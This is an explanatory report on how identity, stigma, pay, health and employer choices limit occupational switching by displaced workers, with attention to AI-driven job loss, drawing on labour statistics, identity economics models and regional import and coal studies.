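# Identity, stigma and occupational switching as limits on adjustment to AI displacement

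## The claim that identity keeps displaced workers out of growing jobs

Economists call workers displaced when they lose their jobs because their employer, industry or occupation is shrinking, not because of anything they did or chose. These workers can look for the same job elsewhere, take a different kind of job, or stop working. Most find another job, but some do not. One explanation, based on identity, is that they see the growing jobs as work for the other sex or a lower class, and taking one would mean feeling diminished or facing contempt. This explanation matters more now that artificial intelligence (AI) may shrink many occupations at once. If it is right, retraining is of limited help to people who would turn down the job it prepares them for.

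The usual example is a man who lost his job as a machine operator or coal miner when the car-parts plant or mine closed. A home-care agency in the same county is advertising for aides to help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat, but he does not apply. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), the US government's ten-year jobs outlook, private health care and social assistance gains over 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, about 37 percent of all new jobs, while production occupations shrink by 0.4 percent. Home health and personal care aides alone account for 847,300 of the new jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). Most of the shift away from factory work came earlier. Production occupations employed 20 percent of working men aged 25 to 54 in 1968 and 7 percent in 2024, according to the American Institute for Boys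 and Men's *Occupations by gender*.

"It's not a skill mismatch, but an identity mismatch," the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz told Claire Cain Miller for her 2017 New York Times article "Why Men Don't Want the Jobs Done Mostly by Women". Others have since repeated his wording, including the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which reproduces the passage in *Why won't more men take service sector jobs?*. Katz said these men could become health workers, but "people have backward views of what their identity is". He called the result "retrospective wait unemployment", meaning looking for the job you used to have.

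That diagnosis was a comment to a reporter, with no estimate of how many men it describes. PHI, an American organisation that campaigns for better jobs in paid care, drew a different lesson from the same article. *Men Avoid Direct Care Jobs, Compounding Workforce Shortage* (2017) noted that women held about 90 percent of nursing-assistant and home-care jobs, a share that had barely changed in a decade of recession and factory losses. PHI recommended higher wages and a career path, which it expected to raise the prestige of the work and so bring in some men. If PHI is right, low pay accounts for a good part of the identity problem.

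### Unemployed, non-employed and out of the labour force

US statisticians classify people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have made specific efforts to find work in the past four weeks, according to the Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Glossary of Labor Force Terms Used in the Current Population Survey*. The labour force is the employed plus the unemployed. Labour force exit means having no paid work and no longer looking for it. Non-employment covers everyone without paid work, whether or not they are looking.

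Katz's waiting man is unemployed if he applies to other mines. If he stays at home and hopes that the old mine reopens, he has left the labour force and is not counted in the unemployment rate. That rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, or 6.9 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A further 5.5 million people wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed, because they had not looked for one in the past four weeks or could not start. Only 328,000 of them were officially "discouraged workers", people who want work and have recently looked for it but believe there is none for them.

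The main American source on displaced workers is a government survey, run every two years, of people who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their position or shift was eliminated. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 642,000 factory workers lost a job they had held for at least three years for one of these reasons. In January 2026, 68.6 percent of them had work, 13.5 percent were unemployed and 17.9 percent were out of the labour force. The puzzle therefore concerns a minority of displaced factory workers. The estimate for displaced miners was only 14,000, far too few for the Bureau to publish percentages.

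These figures record people's status at one point, between a month and three years after the job ended, but not the reasons for it. Age explains some of the exits from the labour force. Across all industries, 9.0 percent of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 were out of the labour force, compared with 48.9 percent of those aged 65 and over, many of whom had presumably retired.

Displaced men can appear to fare worse than women if researchers look only at labour force exit, but not if they look at non-employment, which also includes unemployment. Among displaced workers aged 25 to 54, 12.7 percent of the men had left the labour force, compared with 5.1 percent of the women. But 23.9 percent of the women were unemployed, compared with 12.6 percent of the men, so women were slightly less likely overall to be back at work. The samples are small, and the Bureau describes the re-employment rates of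 men and women as similar.

### What it means for a job to have a code

A coded occupation is one that people associate with a particular sex, class, caste or status. Sex is the easiest code to measure because official statistics count workers by sex. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 83 percent of workers in health-care support, which includes home aides, and 70 percent in office and administrative support in 2025. Men made up 72 percent of production workers and 96 percent of workers in construction and extraction, which includes mining. Occupations in which most workers are women are called female-dominated, or "pink-collar" in journalism. These counts are evidence of a code, but the code itself consists of people's beliefs. The psychologists Schmader and Block (2025) describe gender stereotypes as beliefs that a culture shares and that shape how people see themselves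 and others. They also point out that men do not hold more of the paid care jobs than women in any region of the world.

The work itself does not determine whether a job is seen as men's or women's. In *Why aren't 'manly' men taking 'girly' jobs?* (Solman, 2017), an interview for American public television, the University of Michigan economist Betsey Stevenson said that home aides lift, move and restrain people, and that one can imagine a culture that therefore thought of the job as men's. The gender associated with a job can also change. The American Institute for Boys and Men found that men's share of workers in food preparation and serving rose from 22 percent in 1968 to 51 percent in 2024, though a change that takes half a century does not help a man laid off at fifty. Over the same years, men's share fell from 37 to 23 percent among health-care practitioners and from 40 to 26 percent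 in education, so the large growing fields have become more female.

Class and status are harder to count, and one job can carry several codes. Home care is female-dominated, badly paid and involves washing other people's bodies, and a man who refuses it may be objecting to any of these. The distinction matters for AI. The government's projections have office and administrative support losing 752,100 jobs by 2035, more than any other major group, partly because of AI tools. Most of those workers are women. For a displaced secretary the move into home care crosses no line of sex, though it may well cross one of class. (The forecast assumes that technology advances at about its historical pace, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics concedes that its methods would probably fail if technology moved much faster.)

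Stevenson said that men feel they are doing something girly "either because their friends or their community or because of themselves". Pressure from other people and a man's own discomfort are different mechanisms. An identity cost is the loss a person feels from doing work that conflicts with their idea of who they are, even if nobody sees it. Social image is what a person believes others think of them. Stigma is other people's disapproval, and it can attach to being out of work or claiming benefits as well as to a job. A man who would refuse the aide's job at home but take it two towns away, where no one knows him, is worried about his image. One who would refuse it in both places has an identity cost, or some other reason.

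### Three questions inside one claim

Katz's remark runs together three things that can be true or false separately.

1. Do displaced workers stop working?
2. Do they avoid jobs with a different code from the one they lost?
3. Is identity or stigma the reason?

For identity to explain why displaced workers drop out of work, the same people must avoid growing jobs because of identity, have no other work they would accept, and otherwise be willing and able to work. A laid-off machinist who would never consider care work may drive a lorry instead, so avoiding care work has little effect on his employment. Or he may stop working at 61 because he has a bad back and a pension, in which case identity had little to do with it.

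It is hard to tell whether identity is the reason workers refuse these jobs. One way to make the question precise is to use the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person will accept a given job. If identity matters, a man's reservation wage is higher for a job seen as women's work than for an otherwise identical job seen as men's work, with the same hours, effort and prospects. Economists have a formal model in which the loss of identity affects the choice of job alongside pay. But real jobs are almost never otherwise identical, and at least six other explanations would produce the same refusals, or what look like refusals.

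Lower pay is the most obvious alternative explanation. Average factory pay was $35.19 an hour in June 2025, according to Secard's *June Jobs Report* (2025). The median home health or personal care aide earns $34,900 a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest Growing Occupations*, which is about $17 an hour for full-time work. High earners raise an average but not a median, so the comparison is rough, though that is unlikely to explain a twofold gap. Pay alone could explain why a man turns down a job at half his old wage. But he may no longer be able to earn his old wage anywhere. Only about 49 percent of displaced full-time workers who were back in full-time jobs in January 2026 earned as much as before or more. Stevenson thought the low starting pay "feels somewhat insulting" and that the men also feel stigmatised. Feeling insulted by low pay is as much about status as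 money, so the effects of pay and stigma are hard to separate.

Contrary to Katz, skills may not transfer. In *Multidimensional Skill Mismatch*, Guvenen, Kuruscu and colleagues (2018) measure mismatch as the gap between the mix of skills an occupation requires and a worker's abilities for learning them. Someone who is good with machines may know that they are poor at talking to frightened patients.

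Distance and housing can keep displaced workers from moving to growing jobs, which may be in a city several hours away. A house in a town whose mine has closed sells for little. Disability and retirement benefits give some displaced workers an income without a job, and disability payments may stop if the recipient earns too much, so a low-paid job can add very little. Poor health also limits which jobs people can do, whether or not they receive benefits. Miners and factory workers often have damaged backs, joints or lungs, and an injured man cannot do the lifting that might make home care "men's work" in another culture.

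Finally, employers may reject people who try to switch. A care agency may doubt that a former miner will be gentle, that its clients will want a man to bathe them, or that he will stay once the mine rehires. In employment data, a man who is rejected for jobs as an aide looks the same as one who never applied.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and some are linked to identity. Care work may pay badly partly because women do it. Losing a job can damage a person's health. The sensible question is how much of the non-employment would remain if pay, place, health and employers' choices were equal.

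### Which studies can answer which question

No single kind of study answers all three questions. It makes sense to start with whether people stop working, because if they do not, there is little to explain.

The broadest evidence comes from comparing commuting zones (groups of US counties within which most people live and work) that imports or closures hit hard with zones that escaped. These comparisons show whether employment fell in a place, but not whose. The share of people with jobs can drop because laid-off workers stay at home, because young people never get hired, or because people with jobs move away. Records that track the same person from year to year, such as earnings records, are much better for identifying whose employment fell. They show whether incumbent workers (those already in the industry when the shock came) kept earning, and often in which industry, but seldom why someone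 stopped.

Testing whether people avoid jobs associated with another group requires work histories that record each person's occupation before and after they lose a job. Yavorsky and Dill (2020), *Unemployment pushes more men to take on female-dominated jobs*, is a study of this kind, and its title indicates that some men do take such jobs. Counts of who holds which job are weaker evidence. For example, The Society Pages (2017) reports research by Jill Yavorsky, Philip Cohen and Yue Qian in which men from racial minorities were more likely than white men to work in female-dominated jobs. Those men may mind the association with women less, or employers in male-dominated trades may turn them away more often, and the count would be the same in either case.

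Interviews are the only evidence in which displaced workers explain their reasons at length. But a man may talk about the pay when he objects to the uniform, or the reverse, and those who agree to talk may not be typical. Experiments test reasons more directly by offering the same task at the same wage and changing only its association with a sex or a caste, or only whether the neighbours will find out. Any difference in acceptance then comes from norms about who should do the work or from being seen doing it. Audit studies test whether employers are rejecting the workers by sending them matched applications that differ in one trait, such as sex, and comparing the replies. However, people who accept or refuse a few hours' work in an experiment may have little in common with a machinist choosing his work for the next twenty years.

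Trials of retraining, job-search advice and wage insurance (a payment that makes up part of the difference when a new job pays less) test the rival explanations by removing one barrier, whether skill, information or pay. Researchers can then see whether people switch occupations. If displaced workers complete a nursing-assistant course and take the jobs, lack of skill was a large part of what had stopped them. If they finish the course but do not take the jobs, pay, health, employers and identity all remain possible explanations.

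## Models of job choice that include identity and status

Researchers need to know how identity affects a worker's decision before they can separate its effect from those of pay, health and employers' choices. *Economics and Identity* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2000) introduced the standard model, which adds a person's sense of self to the utility function, the formula economists use to rank someone's options.

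### Identity inside the utility function

In simplified notation, they write utility as

U = U(a, a′, I)

where a stands for the person's own actions, a′ for other people's actions and I for identity. The first two terms cover what economics already covered, such as earning and spending. Identity depends on the social categories a person belongs to, how much status those categories have, how closely the person resembles the category's ideal member, and whether people's actions fit its prescriptions, meaning its rules for how members should behave. If one rule is that men do not wash and dress strangers for a living, a man who becomes a care aide loses some I, and his utility falls even if the pay matches his old job. Akerlof and Kranton leave open whether he knows that this is why he dislikes the idea.

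They then work through a game between two people who share a category. The first would gain V from an activity that the category forbids, but would lose S in identity by doing it. The activity also unsettles the second person, who can restore his sense of self by retaliating, which inflicts a further loss L on the first. For example, the activity could be taking a care job, and the second person could be a friend from the old plant.

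- If S is greater than V, the man refuses the job whether or not his friend would say anything.
- If V is greater than S but smaller than S + L, he would like the job, and the prospect of mockery stops him.
- If V is greater than S + L, he takes the job and puts up with the mockery.

The friend mocks the man only if the discomfort this relieves for the friend outweighs the trouble of doing it. In a town where nobody knows the man, only S applies.

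Most of Akerlof and Kranton's evidence on jobs concerns women entering men's work, such as a coal handler at a power plant whose male colleagues threw her about and pretended to push her onto the conveyor belt. They also note that the share of American women (or men) who would have had to change jobs for the sexes to be spread evenly across occupations fell from two-thirds in 1970 to 53 percent in 1990. They credit the women's movement with weakening the prescriptions about men's and women's work, because neither technology nor workers' endowments had changed dramatically enough to explain the fall. This argument by elimination is weak evidence. The change also came mostly from women, whose share of accountants and auditors rose from 24.6 to 52.7 percent, while men's entry into women's occupations grew far less. If the prescriptions had weakened for both sexes, men should also have switched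 in larger numbers, unless the pay in women's jobs gave them little reason to.

People can also change prescriptions deliberately. Horace Mann, the Massachusetts education secretary, helped turn elementary teaching into women's work in the nineteenth century by arguing that women were milder and purer. In principle, a home-care agency could try to persuade local men that lifting and restraining patients is a man's job. Akerlof and Kranton expect competitive firms to do too little of this, because a rival agency could hire the men whom the campaign had persuaded.

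### Refusing a job to protect a belief about oneself

Akerlof and Kranton take the prescriptions as given, so their model explains little about why a low offer would hurt a man whose category has no rule against the job. In *Over My Dead Body*, Bénabou and Tirole (2009) assume that people are unsure of their own worth and infer it partly from what they do, so accepting a poor offer gives them evidence about their worth.

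Their model has two partners in a disappointing venture, such as a firm or a marriage. While they bargain, both know who was to blame. Later, each remembers this only with probability λ and otherwise infers it from what they demanded and accepted. People also enjoy or dread their prospects in advance, and s measures how much that feeling counts relative to money. If the weaker partner accepts a small share, he may later infer from it that he was at fault, whereas walking out lets him keep hoping that he was not.

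The same reasoning carries over to a job offer, although Bénabou and Tirole do not make that step in this model. A man who accepts a wage w gets it as money and again, with weight s, as a prospect, so it is worth (1 + s)w to him. If he refuses, he gets v, the true value of his alternatives. He also gets s times what he will later believe he is worth, which is v if he remembers the truth and some higher figure h if he does not. Setting the two equal gives his lowest acceptable wage:

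v + (h − v) × s(1 − λ)/(1 + s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that his alternatives are really worth $13 an hour, but after refusing an offer he can tell himself that he is worth $23. If feelings count as much as money (s = 1) and nothing ever reminds him of the truth (λ = 0), he wants at least $18. If he has an even chance of being reminded, he wants at least $15.50. He would refuse a job at $17 in the first case and accept it in the second, though his skills and alternatives are the same. The people around him may matter, since a laid-off miner whose friends all expect the mine to reopen gets few reminders.

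Bénabou and Tirole find that bargaining breaks down more easily when the gap between strong and weak types is wider. This suggests that the displaced workers who have fallen furthest will refuse job offers more often. These refusals don't benefit them, because in this model people who can manage their own beliefs are often worse off for it.

The extra wage the man demands has a ceiling, however much he cares about dignity. With these numbers the ceiling is $10, so he would always take the job at $23. He would refuse it at any wage only if taking it were taboo. *Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2011) models such taboos, and lists the take-up of benefits, choices between work and family, and labour relations among the uses of its theory. If asking what a job pays would show a man that his idea of himself is for sale, he protects that idea by not asking, so a higher wage cannot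 tempt him.

### What a refusal reveals

For anyone who does compare, both accounts come down to one rule. A person with an offer in hand accepts it if

w ≥ b + c

where w is the wage, b is the value of not working and c is the identity cost, all in dollars an hour. The sum b + c is the reservation wage. The value of not working includes benefits, a pension, a wife's or parent's income, free time, and relief from pain that the job would make worse.

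The workers in the table are invented. Each has an offer of a care job at $17 an hour, and the government then considers adding a $2 subsidy.

| Worker | b | c | Lowest acceptable wage | At $17 | At $19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes the job's associations | $13 | $5 | $18 | refuses | accepts |
| Has no such dislike but has a better pension | $18 | $0 | $18 | refuses | accepts |
| Has no such dislike and no better pension | $13 | $0 | $13 | accepts | accepts |
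| Finds the job's associations intolerable | $13 | $30 | $43 | refuses | refuses |

The workers in the top two rows behave identically at every wage. If a worker refuses $17 and then accepts $19, we learn only that b + c is above $17 and no more than $19. Refusals alone cannot show how much of that sum is identity, however many we observe. Akerlof and Kranton had this problem in a small telephone survey about a man or woman thinking of moving into an occupation dominated by the other sex. Where the move was unattractive anyway, they could learn nothing about gender from the answers. To isolate identity, researchers have to change c while holding b and w fixed, as Suanna Oh did in an experiment that offered Indian labourers tasks linked to different castes.

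How identity costs are spread across people matters as much as their average. If everyone in a town is like the worker in the top row, the $2 subsidy raises the share working in care from zero to 100 percent. If instead 60 percent are like the worker in the third row and 40 percent are like the one in the bottom row, the same subsidy changes nobody's decision, and the government spends all of it on people who would have taken the job for $17. The average identity cost in this second town is $12, so a planner who designed a subsidy for the average worker would offer $8, which would also change nobody's decision.

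A failed subsidy is therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that identity matters, because a serious back injury can raise b as much as shame raises c.

### When being out of work carries a stigma

So far, identity has only made people less willing to take a job. But other people may think less of a man who does not work, and he may think less of himself. If d is the hourly pay he would give up to avoid that disapproval, the rule becomes w ≥ b + c − d. Suppose d is $3 for the worker in the top row of the table. His lowest acceptable wage falls from $18 to $15, and he takes the care job. If he can call himself retired or disabled and his neighbours accept this, d may drop to zero, and he would then refuse the same job at the same wage.

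*Worker Identity, Employment Fluctuations and Stabilization Policy* (Snower and Lechthaler, 2013) reviews evidence that the loss of well-being from unemployment is large and varies between people. Clark and Oswald found in British survey data that unemployment lowered well-being more than divorce or separation did. Clark later found that unemployment hurts people less when others in their region or household, or their partner, are also out of work. If so, a closure that puts half a town out of work should hurt each of them less than if they had lost their job alone. Winkelmann and Winkelmann found in German data that being outside the labour force hurts less than being unemployed. That fits the idea that some ways of leaving work are respectable, although the people who leave may be those who minded not working least.

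Snower and Lechthaler model workers who choose between two identities. A worker with a pro-work identity suffers from being idle and accepts any wage above b − c. A worker with an anti-work identity suffers from working and accepts only a wage above b + c. Here b is the wage above which a worker would take a job if identity played no role, and c is the monetary value of the suffering. If b were $13 and c were $5, for example, the first worker would accept any wage above $8 and the second only a wage above $18.

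In this model, changing identity is difficult, so people rarely do it. Workers with low earning power become anti-work in the long run because they are out of work so often that a pro-work identity keeps hurting them. Workers with high earning power become pro-work, and those in between keep the identity they already have. A recession lowers what everyone can earn, and some of the people in between become anti-work. When wages recover, the gain from changing back is too small to make it worthwhile, so employment stays permanently lower. A later boom makes people near the upper threshold pro-work but doesn't change back those who became anti-work in the recession. In the simulations, a 5 percent fall in productivity permanently lowers employment, and a wage subsidy that starts at 3.6 percent and fades with the recession prevents this. A late subsidy largely fails because it, too, doesn't raise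 the gain from changing back enough.

Snower and Lechthaler warn that the model is fit only for qualitative conclusions. It also assumes that workers can always have a job at a wage equal to what they produce, so everyone without work has turned a job down. This leaves out, for example, a miner whom no employer will hire. The model also doesn't distinguish between occupations, since an anti-work identity makes all jobs equally unpleasant.

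Permanent conversion also looks uncommon. In *The Declining Labor Market Prospects of Less-Educated Men*, Binder and Bound (2019) used Social Security earnings records to follow men. Among white high-school graduates who dropped out of work for a full year, 66 percent were working again two years later and 83 percent five years later. Something like Snower and Lechthaler's mechanism could still explain why some of the other 17 percent were not working, as could illness or prison.

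### Estimates of what it costs to change occupation

Other economists have tried to measure everything that stops people moving, by comparing how often workers change jobs with what they could have earned by moving. *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment* (Artuc, Chaudhuri and McLaren, 2010) did this for moves between sectors of the US economy, using the Current Population Survey. It found that the obstacles are large on average and vary widely, so the economy adjusts slowly and wages move sharply when trade changes. The variation is needed to explain why the number of people moving between sectors in both directions is much larger than the net change, a fact stressed in a 2008 manuscript of the study. Many of these people must be moving for reasons other than the wage.

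Sharon Traiberman applied a similar method to occupations, using Danish records with 2 to 2.5 million observations a year. In *Quantifying the Distributional Implications of Trade* (2015), an early version of a 2019 article, he put the median cost of changing occupation at around ten years' income. The cost rises by nearly a percentage point with each year of age. Changing sector while keeping the same occupation costs only a third as much, but this option is likely to help workers displaced by AI less. An accounts clerk whose steelworks closes can do the same job at a hospital, whereas a clerk replaced by software may not find that job there, because the hospital can use the software too.

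In the model, each worker also gets a random shock every year that makes some moves easier or harder. People tend to move when the shock favours it, so movers' switching costs are smaller than the median of ten years' income. The high median means that differences in pay alone rarely get people to change occupation.

Identity may be part of these costs, but the estimates cannot show how much. *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization*, published in the US International Trade Commission's journal, notes that such models estimate the costs "without directly measuring them". The costs are residuals, or what is left after the model accounts for pay and whatever else it includes. Traiberman interprets his as the cost of searching and retraining, and adds a separate term for whatever makes an occupation pleasant or unpleasant to everyone. A dislike of care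 work shared by all workers would end up in that second term, while reluctance specific to former machinists would look like a high cost of moving from machines to care. Even rejection by employers can enter as a preference, because the model treats a worker forced out of work by bad luck as having "chosen" non-employment.

Separate estimates for men and women, such as Masha Brussevich's (2018), could narrow the possible explanations a little. A husband and wife live equally far from the nearest hospital, so distance cannot explain why entering health care would be harder for him than for her. Differences in skills could explain it, as could the preferences of hospitals and patients.

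### Why falling pay does not account for the withdrawal

The simplest alternative to all these models leaves out identity. Employers need fewer men without degrees, so these men's wages fall, and those whose reservation wage is now above the going rate stop working. Demand for their labor falls while the supply curve stays fixed. In the acceptance rule, w drops while b and c do not change.

Binder and Bound argue that falling pay does not adequately explain why less-educated American men left the labour force. Between 1973 and 2015, the hourly earnings of the typical man aged 25 to 54 with only a high-school diploma fell by 18.2 percent after inflation, from $21.40 to $17.50. Nearly all such men were in the labour force in the late 1960s, but only 85.3 percent were by 2015. To explain the second decline by the first, researchers have had to assume a labour supply elasticity of about 0.4,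 meaning that a 10 percent pay cut reduces work by 4 percent. Binder and Bound think this implausibly large for men, because the huge pay rises between 1900 and 1970 hardly changed how many of them worked. Even an elasticity of 0.4 would predict a drop in work of only 7 or 8 percent. Men also kept leaving after 1995, when wages were fairly stable.

If w held steady and men still left, then either fewer of them were getting offers or something else in the rule had changed. One candidate is relative status, a worker's standing compared with others, which is often measured by pay rank and can fall while his own pay stays the same. Binder and Bound report that college graduates earned on average 26 percent more per hour than high-school graduates in 1980 and 68 percent more in 2015. Pinghui Wu has used work histories to estimate how far such relative losses drive men out of the labour force.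 Those histories are also evidence on occupational switching.

Disability benefits would raise b and offer a respectable way to stop working, but Binder and Bound find that they explain little of the rise in non-participation. Their upper estimate is that growth in the main federal programme accounts for a quarter of the increase among high-school graduates aged 45 to 54, and much less among younger men. They suggest that applying for disability benefits may permanently alter how a man sees himself. Most men who barely work live mainly on the income of other household members, which makes up more than 80 percent of the household's total for those aged 25 to 34.

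Binder and Bound propose that marriage affects whether men work, because a man who supports a family, or expects to, has a reason to hold a job beyond what the wage buys for himself. Fewer men without degrees now form stable families, and more live with their parents, who can support them. Among white high-school graduates aged 35 to 44, the share living with a parent rose from 4 percent in 1970 to 13 percent in 2015. Binder and Bound estimate that, among men aged 25 to 34, lower participation by married men explains only about a quarter of the total decline in participation. The rest comes from fewer men being married and from unmarried men working less.

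Binder and Bound call their assessment of the link between marriage and men's work informal. It cannot settle whether the decline in marriage or the decline in work came first, because men without steady work are also less likely to marry. Binder and Bound accept that each affects the other, since falling demand for men's work reduces marriage, which weakens men's reason to look for work. They doubt that anyone can divide the decline in work neatly among separate causes.

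Being a provider is also an identity in Akerlof and Kranton's sense, but it differs from being a machinist or a man who does not do women's work, and it leads to a different prediction. A man who no longer expects to support a family has as little reason to take a warehouse job as a care job at the same pay. If he is instead put off by care work because it is seen as women's work, he will turn down the care job and take the warehouse job.

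## Comparisons of regions hit by imports, factory decline and mine closures

Economists usually compare places to find out whether people stop working when an industry shrinks. For example, two towns might each have a fifth of their workers in factories, but one makes furniture, which China exports in huge quantities, and the other makes something China hardly exports. Both go through the same recessions and national policy changes. If employment falls further in the furniture town after the imports arrive, the imports are a plausible cause.

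Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared the 722 commuting zones that cover the US mainland. After inflation, annual imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007. They measured each zone's exposure as

exposure = sum over industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ workers in the zone

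Take a zone with 50,000 workers and 4 percent of the country's furniture jobs, and suppose that furniture imports from China grow by $2.5 billion. The zone's share of that growth is $100 million, or $2,000 per worker. (These numbers are invented, but $2,000 is close to the median zone's exposure in the 2000s.)

Comparing regions by their exposure to imports alone can understate the jobs lost to imports. If Americans start buying more furniture, for example, both imports and jobs in the furniture towns rise. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that shifts imports but should not affect local jobs in any other way. Their instrument was the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany and Japan, which depends on how competitive Chinese factories have become and not on what Americans want to buy. The estimated loss of factory jobs was more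 than three times as large with the instrument as without it.

The instrument fails if something else, such as automation, weakened the same industries in every rich country and let Chinese factories take their customers. Autor and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. But they found that the zones that later faced the most imports had not lost factory jobs faster than other zones over the 1970s and 1980s combined.

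### How employment fell in the exposed places

The table shows the percentage-point change over ten years in the share of adults aged 16 to 64 in each situation, for each extra $1,000 of imports per worker. That is roughly the difference in exposure between zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles between 2000 and 2007.

| | All adults | No college | Some college or a degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.59 |
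| Other jobs | −0.18 | −0.53 | +0.17 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.28 | +0.12 |
| Out of the labour force | +0.55 | +0.83 | +0.30 |

For all adults and for those with college, the changes in other jobs are too small to distinguish from zero.

More people in these places are without work, and labour force exit accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. Early retirement cannot fully explain this, because exit also accounted for 68 percent of the fall in employment among people under 35, compared with 84 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

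Benefits rose too. The increase in the number of people on federal disability insurance equalled about a tenth of the fall in employment. Total government payments to individuals grew by $58 a year per resident, while wage and salary income fell by $549 per working-age adult. Of the $58, disability insurance accounted for $8.40 and Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lose their jobs to imports, accounted for 23 cents. In terms of the acceptance rule, a generous disability award may have raised the value of not working for some people, but it can't explain why most of those without a job weren't working.

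The results for jobs outside manufacturing fit the identity explanation least well. Weekly pay in these jobs fell by about 0.8 percent for each $1,000 of imports, and adults without college lost nearly as many jobs outside factories as inside them. If shops and hospitals in these towns had been short of staff because former factory workers would not apply, they would have had a reason to raise pay. Autor and colleagues attribute the declines to laid-off households spending less locally and to former factory workers competing for the remaining jobs. Care work could still have been an exception, since their category of other jobs combines care aides with bricklayers and lorry drivers.

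Imports from China were only one reason that factory jobs disappeared. Autor and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the fall in the share of adults with factory jobs between 1990 and 2007 to growth in China's capacity to export. Charles, Hurst and Schwartz (2018), in *The Transformation of Manufacturing and the Decline in U.S. Employment*, compared regions by how much manufacturing they lost for any reason in the 2000s and found large and persistent falls in employment rates, hours and wages. They concluded that manufacturing decline was a substantial cause of falling employment, particularly among less-educated people of prime working age. Nationally, the average man aged 21 to 55 worked 185 fewer hours in 2016 than in 2000, or 9.5 percent less. BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, notes that this long decline was as large as the temporary one in the 1982 recession.

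Charles and colleagues doubt that policies to promote manufacturing would help less-educated workers much, because factories now use more machinery and more skilled staff. If they are right, a man waiting for the old kind of factory job will probably not get one even if the factory reopens.

### Shocks to men's jobs and to women's jobs

The identity explanation usually concerns men, so it matters whether men and women fare differently when their industries shrink. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, split each zone's exposure to Chinese imports into male and female parts, based on how many men and women worked in each local industry. They studied adults aged 18 to 39 in these zones from 1990 to 2014. They report effects for each rise of one percentage point in Chinese imports as a share of American spending on the goods concerned, which is about the average rise over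 a decade.

After a shock of this size, young men and women lost similar numbers of factory jobs, about one for every hundred people of each sex. But men's total employment fell by 1.5 percentage points and women's by only 0.9. Men's refusal to take jobs usually held by women cannot explain all of the men's loss, because even if every man who lost a factory job refused all other work, men's employment would fall by only about one point. Young men must also have lost jobs in other industries, perhaps partly because mines and other firms that supply factories, many of which employ mostly men, cut jobs as well.

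The results for shocks to one sex's industries fit the identity explanation better. When the shock hit men's industries, the share of men in factory jobs fell by 2.8 points more than the share of women. Men's overall employment fell by 3.1 points more than women's, so men made up none of the loss in other sectors. When the shock hit women's industries, women lost 3.4 points more than men in factory jobs but only 2.2 points more in overall employment, so they seem to have made up about a third of the loss elsewhere. This pattern would appear if women moved into growing service jobs and men did not. But the margins of error are wide, and the same pattern would appear if employers in those services preferred women, or if trouble in men's industries spread to other firms that mostly employ men.

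Among 18-to-25-year-olds, women who were no longer in work were mostly in school, while the men were neither working nor studying. Many of the growing jobs in health and education require study, so the men's decision not to study could also reflect reluctance to prepare for women's work. But men with poor school results or no money for tuition would also not study.

The two kinds of shock had opposite effects on families.

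| Effect of a one-point shock | To men's jobs | To women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married | −3.6 points | +2.0 points |
| Births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried | +3.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Children in poor households | +2.1 points | −1.1 points |

The last figure for women's jobs could be due to chance. Autor and colleagues explain the pattern with Gary Becker's theory that marriage is worth more when one spouse earns much more than the other, because the couple can then divide paid work and housework. The pattern also fits the sociologist William Julius Wilson's argument that women see less reason to marry when few men have secure jobs. The two explanations are hard to separate here, since the shocks lowered men's earnings both in absolute terms and relative to women's.

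Binder and Bound could not settle whether men's work or marriage declined first. They proposed a loop in which the loss of men's jobs reduces marriage, and unmarried men then look for work less. These regional comparisons show only the first effect.

Trade shocks also raised young men's deaths relative to women's by 64 per 100,000 over a decade, and drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for almost a third of the increase. BFI's *The Transformation of Manufacturing and the Decline in US Employment*, a research brief on the study by Charles and colleagues, lists increased drug use among the social effects that make it harder for a region to recover. Drug use that results from job loss can later keep someone from holding a job.

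### Coal booms, busts and disability claims

Coal provides a test that imports do not, because demand for miners first rose and then fell. US coal employment grew from 140,000 in 1969 to 234,000 in 1979, when oil was expensive, and was back to 136,000 by 1990, according to Hanson (2023), in *Local Labor Market Impacts of the Energy Transition*. In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs* (2002), Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders found that fewer people in coal areas took part in disability programmes during the boom and more during the bust.

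Miners with bad backs probably kept working while the pay was good and claimed disability benefits when it was not, since their health did not recover in 1975 and fail again in 1985. The acceptance rule can produce this result from a change in wages alone, without any identity cost.

Most of Britain's coal pits closed in the 1980s and 1990s. Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill argued that the official unemployment figures left out much of the damage, because many men claimed sickness benefits instead of unemployment benefits. They counted these men as "hidden unemployed" if the men would probably have had jobs where work was plentiful. To estimate their number, they compared the share of people claiming sickness benefits in the coalfields with the share in prosperous areas, after allowing for the coalfields' poorer health.

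They interpret what remains after that allowance as a shortage of jobs. But it could also include men whose illness the allowance missed, or men who would have turned down the jobs available in a prosperous town. A sickness claim may also be a more respectable way to be out of work, as the evidence on well-being suggested. Calling these men unemployed assumes that they would take work if it were available, and the claims data can't show whether they would.

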